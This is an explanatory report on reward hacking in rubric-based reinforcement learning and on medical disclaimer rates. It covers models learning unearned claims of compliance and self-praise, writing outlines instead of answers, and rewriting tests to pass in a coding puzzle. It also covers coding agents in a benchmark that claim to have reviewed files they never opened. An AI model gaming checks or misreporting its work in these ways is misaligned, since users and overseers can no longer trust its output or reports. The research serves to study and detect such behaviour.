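The regrading figures are for a model partway through training, and it is not clear which one. Wang and colleagues say the responses came from the imitation route after 600 steps of reinforcement learning, but do not give the student's size. Their default settings for the student with 3 billion parameters (3B) have batches of 512 with eight responses per question, which would make exactly 4,096 responses. However, the larger student may have used the same settings, and a comparison of judges in the same appendix uses responses from the 7B model.

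A separate test gave a much less dramatic result. The researchers used questions held out from training, and a different judge, GPT-4o-mini, strictly graded every response, whether or not it contained a suspicious phrase.

| Test | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Feedback, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Training responses at step 600, original score | 0.830 | 0.894 |
| The same responses, flagged ones regraded | 0.404 | 0.889 |
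| Held-out questions, all strictly graded, 3B student | 0.682 | 0.735 |
| Held-out questions, all strictly graded, 7B student | 0.815 | 0.829 |

The gap between the methods is 0.485 in the training responses, but 0.053 for the 3B student and 0.014 for the 7B student. If three quarters of the imitation model's held-out responses had been as empty as the flagged ones, GPT-4o-mini should have found a much wider gap.

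The most likely explanation is that the two tests used different checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different points in training. The claims became frequent only as reinforcement learning went on, so a version saved early enough would score well under any judge. Wang and colleagues do not state which checkpoints the held-out test used.

GPT-4o-mini's instructions were also more lenient in that they allowed it to withdraw credit only when it classed the whole response as a confirmed case of gaming and had high confidence in that verdict. If it found the signs ambiguous, the ordinary score stood. This protects honest responses that include a line of self-praise, and the instructions include an explicit warning that such a line must not cancel genuine evidence elsewhere. It also lets some empty responses keep their credit. The quotations were more reliable, however, because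 a script confirmed that each one exactly matched the numbered line it cited.

The two sets of figures need not conflict, but they support different conclusions. The regrading is good evidence that a model can drift into making claims its judge rewards heavily, but poor evidence that imitation leaves the finished model half as good. For the 7B student, the held-out scores suggest hardly any difference.

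### Where the claims came from

Wang and colleagues trace the habit to the teacher model. The teacher had the criteria and was trying to score well against them, so it may have added sentences to its answers asserting that they were complete or covered what was required. The student learned to reproduce both the answers and the assertions. Without access to the rubric, it couldn't tell which assertions were true of which criteria, but it could learn that good responses contain such sentences. When reinforcement learning began, some of the eight responses in a group would have included them. The judge wrongly counted them as evidence and scored those responses higher, so GRPO made the assertions more common, and a response could score well without the content it claimed to include.

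The feedback student learned from the same teacher, but the teacher only scored text the student had written. The student had little chance to learn to claim it had met the rubric unless it began such a claim itself or the teacher gave one a high probability at some point in the text.

Wang and colleagues present this only as a possible explanation, and it doesn't easily explain why the Boltzmann response mentions the rubric by name, since the teacher was instructed not to mention it. Either some of the teacher's responses mentioned it anyway, or the student arrived at this wording during reinforcement learning, which would have reinforced any variation that raised the judge's score. The methods also differ in ways other than copied sentences. For example, imitation makes a model's responses less varied, which could affect what it discovers later. A direct test would be to delete the assertions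 from the teacher's text and repeat both stages of training.

In another run, the researchers asked the teacher to write a complete answer using the rubric, without telling it to maximize a score. After 896 steps of reinforcement learning, the imitation model had a different habit, writing instructions for an answer instead of the answer. Its response to a question about why solid-state drives do not need defragmenting included instructions to give a numerical example, in which 100,000 writes shorten a drive's life by 10%, and to discuss the performance implications. The judge gave this response 30 points out of 30.

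Here the researchers flagged any response with at least five bullet points that opened with a word such as "Discuss" or "Provide". The rule flagged 42.6% of responses, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. Wang and colleagues point out that some of the flagged responses may have been proper advice on how to do something. In the feedback model's run, the rule flagged few responses and the scores hardly changed.

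An outline of this kind earns credit because its wording resembles the criteria, even though it doesn't claim to meet them. Most of the criteria reward a response for including something, as Mahmoud and colleagues found for the rubrics they examined. The run also suggests that the teacher's phrasing matters less than the judge. Changing the teacher's instructions replaced one kind of empty text with another, and the same judge accepted both.

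A programming experiment provides better evidence that copied text can create a habit. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle that required combining numbers to reach a target. The model could edit both its solution file and the file containing the test, so it could pass by solving the puzzle, changing the target, or rewriting the test to accept anything. The reward depended only on passing the test, but the researchers checked the arithmetic separately.

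The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. This is a common way to clean training data, but it can't remove solutions that passed by cheating, which made up about 1.2% of those kept. When the researchers trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat. After first learning to imitate o4-mini's solutions, several of the other six also began cheating during reinforcement learning. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated more than 96% of the time, although both had almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began.

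The share of cheating examples also mattered. Khalifa and colleagues made training sets of exactly 2,000 solutions in which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats, and trained three small models on each. In all three models, cheating developed most slowly with the 5% set. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B levelled off at a cheating rate of about 40% with that set and about 50% with the other two. Since everything else stayed fixed, the share of cheating examples must have caused the difference.

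Copying also affected how the models cheated. The 7B model that had imitated o4-mini almost always rewrote the test, while a 3B model trained only with reinforcement learning changed the target to a number it could reach. This makes it more plausible that the claims in Wang and colleagues' study came from a teacher. But copying was neither necessary nor sufficient for cheating, because two models cheated without any examples and Llama 3.1 8B did not cheat after being given them.

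The experiment also removes one possible reason for the near-tie on held-out questions, which is that Wang and colleagues sampled those responses with less randomness than the training responses and so got safer text. In the 7B model that had learned from o4-mini, less randomness raised the rate of cheating from 85.0% to 96.3%.

### A reward with a bonus for self-praise

In ordinary training, nobody knows beforehand which mistakes a judge will make, so it is difficult to tell when a model begins to exploit one. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this problem by deliberately building a known mistake into the scoring. Its test environment, CHERRL, scores each response twice with the same model, Qwen3.5-27B. One judge applies the rubric normally and produces a clean score. The other adds a bonus of up to 0.5 for a particular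 habit. The model in training, Qwen3-4B, receives the total, and the researchers track the clean score separately.

One bonus was for self-praise, such as a closing remark that the response satisfies the user's needs or obeys every instruction. Others were for a favoured word or phrase, a polite or reassuring tone, and a fixed layout. The researchers tried each bonus on instruction-following tasks from the VerInstruct dataset and on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics.

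They dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which the total exceeded the clean score by a set margin and the habit appeared in a set share of the highest-scoring responses. Because any choice of thresholds is arbitrary, they tried twelve combinations and used the step that came up most often.

| Habit that earned the bonus | Onset on VerInstruct | Onset on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | step 478 | step 460 |
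| Favoured word or phrase | step 116 | step 91 |
| Polite or reassuring tone | no hacking | step 68 |
| Fixed layout | step 301 | no hacking |

Self-praise appeared later than any other habit the model learned, but it then became established quickly. On HealthBench, its onset fell between steps 460 and 466 under all twelve combinations, so anyone who had stopped that run at step 400 would have concluded that the model did not learn to praise itself.

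The habit also came with worse answers. A model trained on the clean score reached 47.4 on HealthBench, while one trained with the bonus reached 36.1. This is unsurprising, because a mediocre response with a clean score of 0.5 and the full bonus gets 1.0, more than a careful response that scores 0.9 and contains no self-praise.

The paper explains early and late onset with an odds ratio, which measures how strongly a habit is associated with high clean scores at the start of training. Suppose a polite closing appears in 30 of 100 high-scoring responses and 20 of 100 low-scoring ones. The odds are 30/70 and 20/80, so the ratio is about 1.7. Ordinary training towards better answers would then make polite closings more common even without a bonus, and the model would soon produce enough of them for the bonus to take effect. The same training would make a habit with a ratio below 1 less common,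 so that habit has to spread despite it. On this account, self-praise came late because it seldom accompanied good answers at the start of training.

This is plausible, but it rests on few runs, and some of the paper's figures don't fit it well. The researchers repeated two of the runs with maximum bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, and measured the odds ratio over the first 30 and the first 60 steps. That allows six comparisons between the fixed layout on VerInstruct and the favoured phrase on HealthBench. The layout had the higher ratio in five of them, but it started later every time. Ratios from different datasets may not be comparable, and how hard a habit is to produce clearly matters too. Raising the maximum bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 made the phrase start at step 70 instead of step 133, and the layout at step 262 instead of step 316.

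The researchers saw no hacking when the bonus rewarded a polite tone on VerInstruct or a fixed layout on HealthBench. They suggest that the tone and layout are so rare in their respective kinds of task that the model hardly ever produced them by chance, which left training little to reinforce. Longer training might have changed the result.

Self-praise could also be hard to detect. The researchers gave two simple monitors a few responses from each of 16 points in training, along with the model's reasoning, and asked whether each point showed signs of hacking. Both missed the self-praise on HealthBench. An AI agent that could compare early responses with late ones dated its appearance to within six steps. A closing line of self-praise looks harmless in a single response and becomes suspicious only when it appears in most responses but was absent from earlier ones.

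An experiment that adds a reward bonus for self-praise is evidence that a model can learn this habit from reward alone, and that its answers can get worse as it does. It can't measure how common the habit is, because the researchers chose to reward self-praise and set the size of the bonus. How common it is depends on how often ordinary judges reward self-praise without being set up to do so.

### Judges with no planted bonus

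In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested whether ordinary judges give credit to responses that lack the required content. They took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for some criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied the criterion but keep the general statements around it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When the researchers instead deleted the general statements and kept the required content, the judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. For GPT-4o-mini, having the required content instead of the general statements raised the chance of credit by only about 11 percentage points.

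Fan and Yoon also trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench questions with each of these judges. The training reward rose while scores from three stronger judges fell. Fan and Yoon report that credit for missing content persisted throughout training, but not that it increased. The deletion test therefore explains how empty text can earn a reward, but it doesn't show that the model came to write more of it.

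*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026), a paper about building better judges, contains the clearest count of such claims from ordinary training. Liu and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO under several judges, with no bonus for self-praise and no earlier training to imitate a teacher. They then tested the resulting models on IFEval and MulDimIF, two sets of prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as length and the use of capitals.

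| Training | Claims of compliance in 541 IFEval responses | Claims of compliance in 1,200 MulDimIF responses | IFEval prompts fully satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 14 | 72.1% |
| Rubric-ARM, a judge that only reads | 56 | 228 | 63.4% |
| Rubric-RM, a judge that only reads | 1 | 47 | 75.0% |
| ReVeR, a judge that can run programs (two versions) | 2 and 2 | 20 and 25 | 76.0% and 76.0% |

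Under Rubric-ARM, claims of compliance became 56 times as common on IFEval and 16 times as common on MulDimIF. The original model already made such claims occasionally, which gave GRPO something to reinforce. A teacher's text can supply the first examples, but a model that has been through ordinary instruction training may already produce enough of them itself.

Rubric-RM also judges only by reading, yet training with it barely produced the habit on IFEval. How often a model learns to make these claims therefore depends heavily on the judge, and a rate from one study can't be generalized to all rubric training. Liu and Wang trained each model only once, however, so some of the difference between judges could be luck. The low number of claims under ReVeR is what one would expect from a judge that counts words with a program, since a claim can't change the word count. But ReVeR also writes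 different rubrics and scores responses one at a time, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

Accuracy fell under Rubric-ARM because the model added text around its answers that broke the instructions. Most of the answers themselves were as good as before. IFEval's looser scoring also tries each response without its first line, its last line and any bold or italic markings. Scored that way, the model satisfied 75.4% of prompts, up from 74.5% before training. On MulDimIF, it failed 63% of the requirements about capitals, up from 4%. For instance, a reply that must be entirely in lower case fails if the model appends a normally capitalised sentence claiming to have followed the instructions.

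A judge that compares chat responses by reading them would have missed this. On Arena-Hard, which uses such a judge, the same model's score rose from 52.9 to 62.0, but most of the gain disappeared when the scoring corrected for style.

Liu and Wang also used Rubric-ARM without GRPO. They had the original model write eight responses to each prompt, had the judge pick the best and the worst, and trained the model to prefer the best to the worst. The share of IFEval prompts it fully satisfied rose from 72.1% to 73.9%. The responses all came from a model that rarely claimed compliance, so the judge seldom had such a claim to reward. Under GRPO, by contrast, the judge kept judging new responses from a model that its earlier verdicts had already changed.

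## Medical disclaimers rewarded as rubric items

Medical disclaimers can earn credit without any error by the judge, unlike claims of compliance, which earned credit because a judge mistook them for evidence. Medical rubrics often include an item for a disclaimer, and a typical one awards points if the response advises the user "to consult a healthcare provider before taking any action". A judge that awards points for this advice has applied the rubric correctly, whether or not the advice helps the user.

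Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, published the most direct evidence on such items in May 2026. They trained models on medical and scientific rubrics and looked separately at two ways a rising score can mislead. The judge may credit criteria the response does not meet, or the response may meet the criteria and still be a worse answer.

### The training judges and the panel that checked them

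The researchers trained their main model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using GRPO with groups of 16 responses. They used either 12,519 medical questions or 19,806 scientific ones, with rubrics from RubricHub, which Wang and colleagues also used. For each subject, the researchers ran the training once with a weak judge and once with a strong one, and kept everything else the same.

They chose the judges by comparing candidates with a reference panel of three newer models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, is much cheaper to run than the strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, which is partly why weak judges remain common. GPT-4o-mini's errors were mostly on the lenient side. On science questions, 19.8% of its verdicts marked a criterion as met when most of the panel said it wasn't, and only 4.4% made the opposite error.

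The panel had no influence on training. Every 25 steps, the researchers had the model answer the same 300 held-out questions and picked out the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

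The sums run over every criterion of every question. $w$ is the criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if the training judge has newly credited it, and $J$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the panel unanimously rejects the one worth 3, the rate is 3/10, or 30%. The rate stays at 30% even if two of the three panel members also reject the criterion worth 2, so it tends to understate the problem.

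| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

In larger models, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, the rate under the weak medical judge again began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

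Some of that rise in the rate may reflect fewer genuine gains rather than more false ones. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score for the 7B model climbed from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then stalled, while the training judge's score kept rising. HealthBench scores, graded by a different model, GPT-4.1, followed a similar pattern. With the weak judge, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. Training with the strong judge brought it to 0.316.

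The panel's rejections can be mistaken. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with those of medical experts, using a score that averages how well a judge identifies passes and failures. The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, the strong training judge (GPT-OSS-120B) 80.2, and the weak one (GPT-4o-mini) 76.3. By this measure the panel was hardly better than the strong judge. But the experts had graded ordinary responses from GPT-4 models, and a weak judge probably does worse on responses that training has fitted to its mistakes.

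The researchers also had GPT-5.4 describe why the training judge had erred in each of 53,447 cases. The errors were split fairly evenly between accepting part of a multi-part requirement, crediting something the response never stated, and accepting a response that matched the topic but not the exact claim. In 16.6% of cases, the response made the main point but left out a required reason, contrast or qualification. In one of these, the judge had accepted a recommendation without the required explanation of why it was necessary. A response that says only "see a doctor" could likewise pass a criterion that also requires a reason.

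Running three large models at every checkpoint is expensive, so the researchers devised a second measure that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. They showed the model the rubric, had it write ten responses to each question, and calculated how probable the same model would find those responses with and without the rubric in view:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left(\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}\right)$$

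Each $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the model's answers without the rubric come to resemble those it writes with the rubric. Within each run, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judges, the gap stopped improving midway through training, so a developer could have used it to decide when to end training. But it cannot reveal a badly designed rubric, because it is measured against answers written to that rubric.

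When given the rubric, the original model scored 0.75 on the medical questions, about twice the best score it reached without the rubric after training. It could therefore write much of the required content before training, but without the rubric it lacked information about which content would earn points. A model without that information can raise its score most easily with sentences that earn points under many different rubrics.

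### Points for including things

The researchers had a language model sort 12,956 rubric items from 500 questions to see what the rubrics rewarded. Presence-based criteria, which a response meets by containing something, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which it meets by avoiding a fault such as a false claim, carried 8.6%. The remaining 1.1% fit neither group. The imbalance is understandable, since a rubric writer can list the facts that belong in an answer much more easily than all the ways it might mislead.

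| What the item rewards | Share of weight | Satisfied before training | Satisfied after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific factual statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of required items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and clarity | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Leaving out unwanted content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
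| Freedom from factual error | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

Disclaimer items gained about 35 points, the most of any category. They carried 8.4% of the weight, so their gain added about 2.9 points (35 × 0.084) to overall satisfaction, just over a fifth of its 13.5-point rise.

A likely reason is that one sentence about seeing a doctor can satisfy the disclaimer item in hundreds of rubrics, while a statement that plasma volume rises faster than red cell mass in pregnancy earns points under very few. This explanation fits the modest gain on style items less well, since style requirements also vary little from one question to the next. However, the model already satisfied over half of the style items before training, which left less room for improvement.

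These figures almost certainly come from the medical run with the strong judge. Mahmoud and colleagues do not say which run the category breakdown comes from, but in the same analysis the average response grows from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, or 2.8 times. They report the same growth for the strong judge's medical run, while responses under the weak judge grew 4.1 times. The rise in disclaimers therefore happened under a judge that agreed with the panel on 92.1% of criteria, and a more accurate judge would probably have rewarded it too.

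The 60.4% covers only questions whose rubric had a disclaimer item, so it is not the share of all answers that contained a disclaimer and cannot show whether the model also began adding them elsewhere. The researchers also don't say how many of the new disclaimers were specific to the question and how many were boilerplate.

Doctors wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, which was not used in training. Disclaimer items carried 18.6% of the weight, and satisfaction of these items rose from 45.4% to 56.2%, almost exactly the same gain as for lists of required items. The model's habit of adding disclaimers carried over to these new questions, but the increase no longer stood out from its other gains.

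### Ratings without the rubric

The panel also compared answers from before and after training without seeing the rubric, rating each from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Mahmoud and colleagues state that these ratings come from the strong judge's medical run.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
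| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The panel had a clear majority winner both with and without the rubric on 432 of 500 questions. On 304 of those, the panel preferred the trained model's answer when judging with the rubric and the original model's answer when judging without it.

The safety rating tests the disclaimers most directly, because judges are instructed to reward appropriate caveats and mark down answers that lack important ones. The model satisfied more than twice as many disclaimer items as before, and if the new disclaimers had filled real gaps, the rating should have risen. It fell by 0.15, but rose by 0.03 on HealthBench, so the most reasonable reading is that safety barely changed.

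Factual correctness scores fell partly because the answers got longer. The scale is based on the number of errors, so an answer with one or two gets about 5 and an answer with three or four gets about 3. If one claim in ten is false, an answer with 10 claims contains one error and an answer with 30 contains three, so the longer answer scores lower even though its claims are just as reliable. The correlations fit this explanation. When the model satisfied more presence-based criteria on the same question, its answers tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but the proportion of false claims hardly changed (−0.01), though a patient reading the longer answer would still see more false statements.

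The instructions also required the judges to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The preference for the original model therefore depends somewhat on how the researchers weighed brevity against coverage. Some patients might prefer the more complete answer.

These results do not show that the disclaimer items caused the lower ratings. Of all the categories, satisfying these items correlated most strongly with response length, at 0.42, but a sentence about seeing a doctor cannot account for an extra 3,700 characters. The researchers compared each question only with itself at different points in training. That removes differences in difficulty between questions, but any two quantities that both rise during training will still correlate. The researchers call the link correlational and propose changing the mix of criteria as a next step.

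They also trained each configuration only once, so the effect sizes could differ in a repeat. The general pattern is less likely to be due to chance, since judges without the rubric preferred the original model in all four runs. The overall rating fell more than twice as much under the weak judges as under the strong ones.

### When advice to see a doctor is the work

A claim that work was reviewed is separate from the work itself, but advice to see a doctor is harder to classify. For someone with a dangerous symptom, that advice may be the most valuable line in the answer, so including it would count as doing the work. If so, the rise from 25.6% to 60.4% could be a real improvement.

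Advice to see a doctor is useful when it reflects a judgement about whether the user needs care, how soon, and which signs would change the answer. *MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a test of medical answers in English and Chinese, checks for that judgement in two ways. Its removal test deletes "consult your doctor" and all similar phrases, then checks whether the remaining text still helps the user judge the situation. It also scores how usable the guidance is, from 1 (best) to 5. "See a doctor" alone scores 4 or 5, while advice to seek care if symptoms last beyond 48 hours or a fever passes 38.5°C scores 1.

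Suppose an adult writes that they have had a sore throat and a temperature of 38°C since yesterday, and asks whether they need antibiotics. A model explains that most sore throats are viral, that antibiotics don't help with those, and that rest, fluids and paracetamol usually do. It could then end in either of these ways:

- "Please consult a healthcare provider before taking any action."
- "See a doctor if you are no better after 48 hours or your temperature goes above 38.5°C. Get emergency help if you have trouble breathing or can't swallow your own saliva."

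Readers lose nothing if the boilerplate is deleted. Taken literally, it would even mean waiting to see a medical professional before resting or drinking fluids. Without the specific warning, though, they wouldn't know when to stop treating themselves at home.

The rubric item quoted earlier rewards advice to consult a healthcare provider before taking any action. The boilerplate meets it almost word for word. The specific warning recommends a doctor only under certain conditions, so a strict judge could mark the item as not met. A more accurate judge would not fix this, because the fault lies in the item. An item that required the warning signs and the timing would reward the specific warning, which is the better ending.

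The boilerplate would also fit an answer to someone with crushing chest pain, who should call an ambulance. Because it fits both people equally well, it doesn't help either of them tell how serious their situation is.

Deployed models give more varied advice than that sentence. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, collected 908 answers from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 to 227 real patient queries. A doctor and a psychologist had rated 34% of the queries as low in urgency, meaning that online advice would be enough at first. Yet 97% of the answers recommended a medical professional in some form, so a reader could learn almost nothing about the patient's condition from the presence of that advice.

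The strength of the advice was much more informative. Of the 213 answers that urged the patient to seek care urgently, only 15 were replies to low-urgency queries. Of the 160 replies to high-urgency queries, 156 recommended a professional explicitly or urgently. A check that only tests whether an answer mentions a doctor misses this difference. The ratings are approximate because GPT-4o assigned them, and its agreement with two doctors ranged from moderate to substantial. Reis and colleagues did not check whether the medical advice was correct.

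Statements about the model's own limits may be less informative. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* describes a test with ten invented cases of acute eye symptoms. How often DeepSeek R1's answers to a case included a disclaimer, such as a statement that it was not a physician, had almost no linear relationship with how often they were potentially harmful, so a patient could not have used the disclaimers to pick out the riskier answers.

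Evidence on whether disclaimers change people's behavior is also mixed. Reis and colleagues cite one experiment in which people who heard a disclaimer were significantly more likely to contact a health professional, and other work suggesting that disclaimers alone have little effect. They suspect the type of disclaimer matters.

### Counting disclaimers in deployed models

In the best-known count, medical disclaimers became less frequent in released models between 2022 and 2025, the opposite of what one might expect if developers commonly train on rubrics like these. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked 17 language models 500 medical questions, three times each. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from 2023 models, 7.5% from 2024 models and 0.97% from 2025 models.

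They counted only statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. They excluded suggestions to consult a physician because those don't describe the model's own limits. But Mahmoud and colleagues' example of a disclaimer item rewards those suggestions. A model could have started recommending a doctor in every answer without changing this count.

The trend also rests on few models, with only GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2022 and four models from 2025. These years are release dates; the researchers queried every model between February and April 2025. The reported averages for medical images, which fall from 19.6% to 1.05%, are harder to interpret because one of the four 2025 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, included disclaimers in 26% to 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image. A simple average over the four models would be about 10%, not 1.05%.

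In *Curbside Chatbots*, a much larger audit, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) gave 41 models 19 mental-health cases in August 2026. They wrote each case as if it came from a clinician, a caregiver or the patient, and followed it with one of five requests for recommendations. Of the 35,055 answers, 85% advised consulting a professional and 11% said that the model was an AI, was not a doctor, or was not qualified to give medical advice.

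The 85% figure may be somewhat high. GPT-5.6 Luna did the counting, and in a sample of 200 answers it found advice to consult a professional in 85%, while human coders found it in 74%. The human coders often disagreed about what counted as such advice, but they agreed much more on the not-qualified statements.

Models recommended consulting a professional in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers and in 66% of answers to clinicians. If the models had added the same sentence to every answer, the two rates would be the same. However, the clinicians' versions of the questions also named the diagnosis more often, so the models may have been responding partly to that.

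Twenty-one models included a not-qualified statement in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus included one in 91%. Adding or removing a few models could therefore shift the 11% average considerably.

The rise from 0.97% to 11% therefore doesn't show that disclaimers have returned. Flathers and colleagues studied a different set of models and only mental health, using detailed cases instead of short search-style questions. Results differed widely even for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which both studies tested. Sharma and colleagues found not-qualified statements in 80.7% of its answers about mental health, while Flathers and colleagues found them in 4% of its answers to clinicians, 24% to caregivers and 12% to patients. The model version may have changed between the studies, but the questions and the counting method also changed. The 85% is even less comparable with the earlier series, because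 Sharma and colleagues did not count that kind of advice.

Disclaimer rates for images vary just as widely. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy*, GPT-4o added a disclaimer to 96.9% of its answers about children's hip X-rays, while Sharma and colleagues report rates as low as 1–2% for late-2024 OpenAI models on chest X-rays. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* reports disclaimers in 82.8% of text answers about back pain but 28% of answers that involved images.

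Xu and colleagues measured how much disclaimers get in the way of an answer, which is closer to what a reader would notice. Across 21,600 answers from five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average score was about 1.00 on a scale where 1 means no meaningful burden and 5 means disclaimers dominate. Missing medical content was a much bigger problem, averaging between 2.2 and 2.9 on a similar scale. The questions were all low-risk requests for information, so models may hedge more when someone describes alarming symptoms.

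These counts weigh against any simple claim that language models are adding more disclaimers over time. Statements that the model is not a doctor are now rare in many models. Advice to see a professional is very common, but without an earlier count by the same method, nobody can say whether it has become more common. The counts do not contradict Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that a model learns to add disclaimers when its rubrics reward them. A released model has also been trained for other goals, possibly including brevity, and its developer may have decided how often it should mention its limits.

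To test properly for drift, researchers would need to ask successive versions of a model the same questions and separately count statements that the model is not qualified, bare advice to see a doctor, and specific warnings. Flathers and colleagues designed their audit so that others can repeat it on new models. To link any change to training, researchers would also need the developers' rubrics.

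## Coding agents that report reviews they did not finish

A coding agent's log can easily be checked to see whether the agent opened a file, whereas it is hard to establish whether a disclaimer helped a patient. In September 2026, Smyth and colleagues compared agents' review claims with their logs using OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks. In their prompts, they asked each agent how it had scoped its review and did not encourage it to make up an answer.

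### Five reviews and a lenient test

Each task asked for a one-page report on a large set of files in which the researchers had planted between one and four defects.

| Task | Files | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4, including full card numbers that the service stores and returns |
| Security review of an infrastructure configuration | 100 | 1, a fraud alarm whose response is switched off |
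| Decision on whether to release a payments service | 221 | 4, including a function that checks permission for only the first account in a batch |
| Vetting of mathematical proofs before sign-off | 240 | 3 incorrect steps |
| Work plan drawn from a software team's backlog | 519 | 3, including a backup job that reports success while failing |

Eight of the twelve models were proprietary and ran in their makers' command-line programs. The other four had openly available weights and ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's program. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs.

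A file counted as touched if a command's output showed the agent at least one line that appeared in no other file. A search result could be enough, but a filename was not. An agent that saw one such line of a long file therefore got credit for the whole file.

A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then read the final message and any saved report from each incomplete run, along with a list of the files the agent had missed. It decided whether the agent had claimed to have read everything, admitted the gap, or done neither. The judge gave the same verdict in all eight repetitions for 91.1% of these runs. Most disagreements were about whether a report claimed full coverage or just didn't mention the gap. The repetitions show that chance had little effect on the totals, but they can't rule out a mistake that the judge makes every time.

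### What the agents said about incomplete reviews

Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). In 52.8% of those incomplete runs they claimed full coverage, in 27.5% they did not mention the missed files, and in 19.6% they said they had missed files. Smyth and colleagues call the first two kinds of report misleading.

| Model | Runs that touched every file | Incomplete runs: claimed full coverage | Incomplete runs: gap not disclosed | Incomplete runs: gap admitted |
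|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
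| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 74% | 9% | 18% |

A test that counted only false statements would have ranked Grok-4.6 as by far the most honest model, although about three quarters of its incomplete reviews were misleading. Differences between the proprietary models may also come from their command-line programs, which give them different instructions and tools.

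In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. In another, Claude Opus 5 said it had read all 221 modules of the payments service and added "not a sample". It had not read 46 of them, including the one with the only planted defect missing from its report. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, so losing track of a file or two can't explain most of the false claims.

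Other reports were misleading but contained no false statements. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true. But compiling a file does not show its contents to the agent, and the agent had never opened 85 of the modules. A reader would probably assume that it had read them all.

The lenient test also let some exaggeration through. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. In one of the proof reviews, GPT-5.6-sol touched all 240 files and reported having read them, though only 57% of the lines had reached it. OverclaimBench does not count this as an overclaim. (The agent did find all three defects.)

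These rates do not describe ordinary coding work. The researchers used large sets of files and scattered the evidence across them, partly because simpler sets did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made Anthropic's models look worse.

### Missed defects

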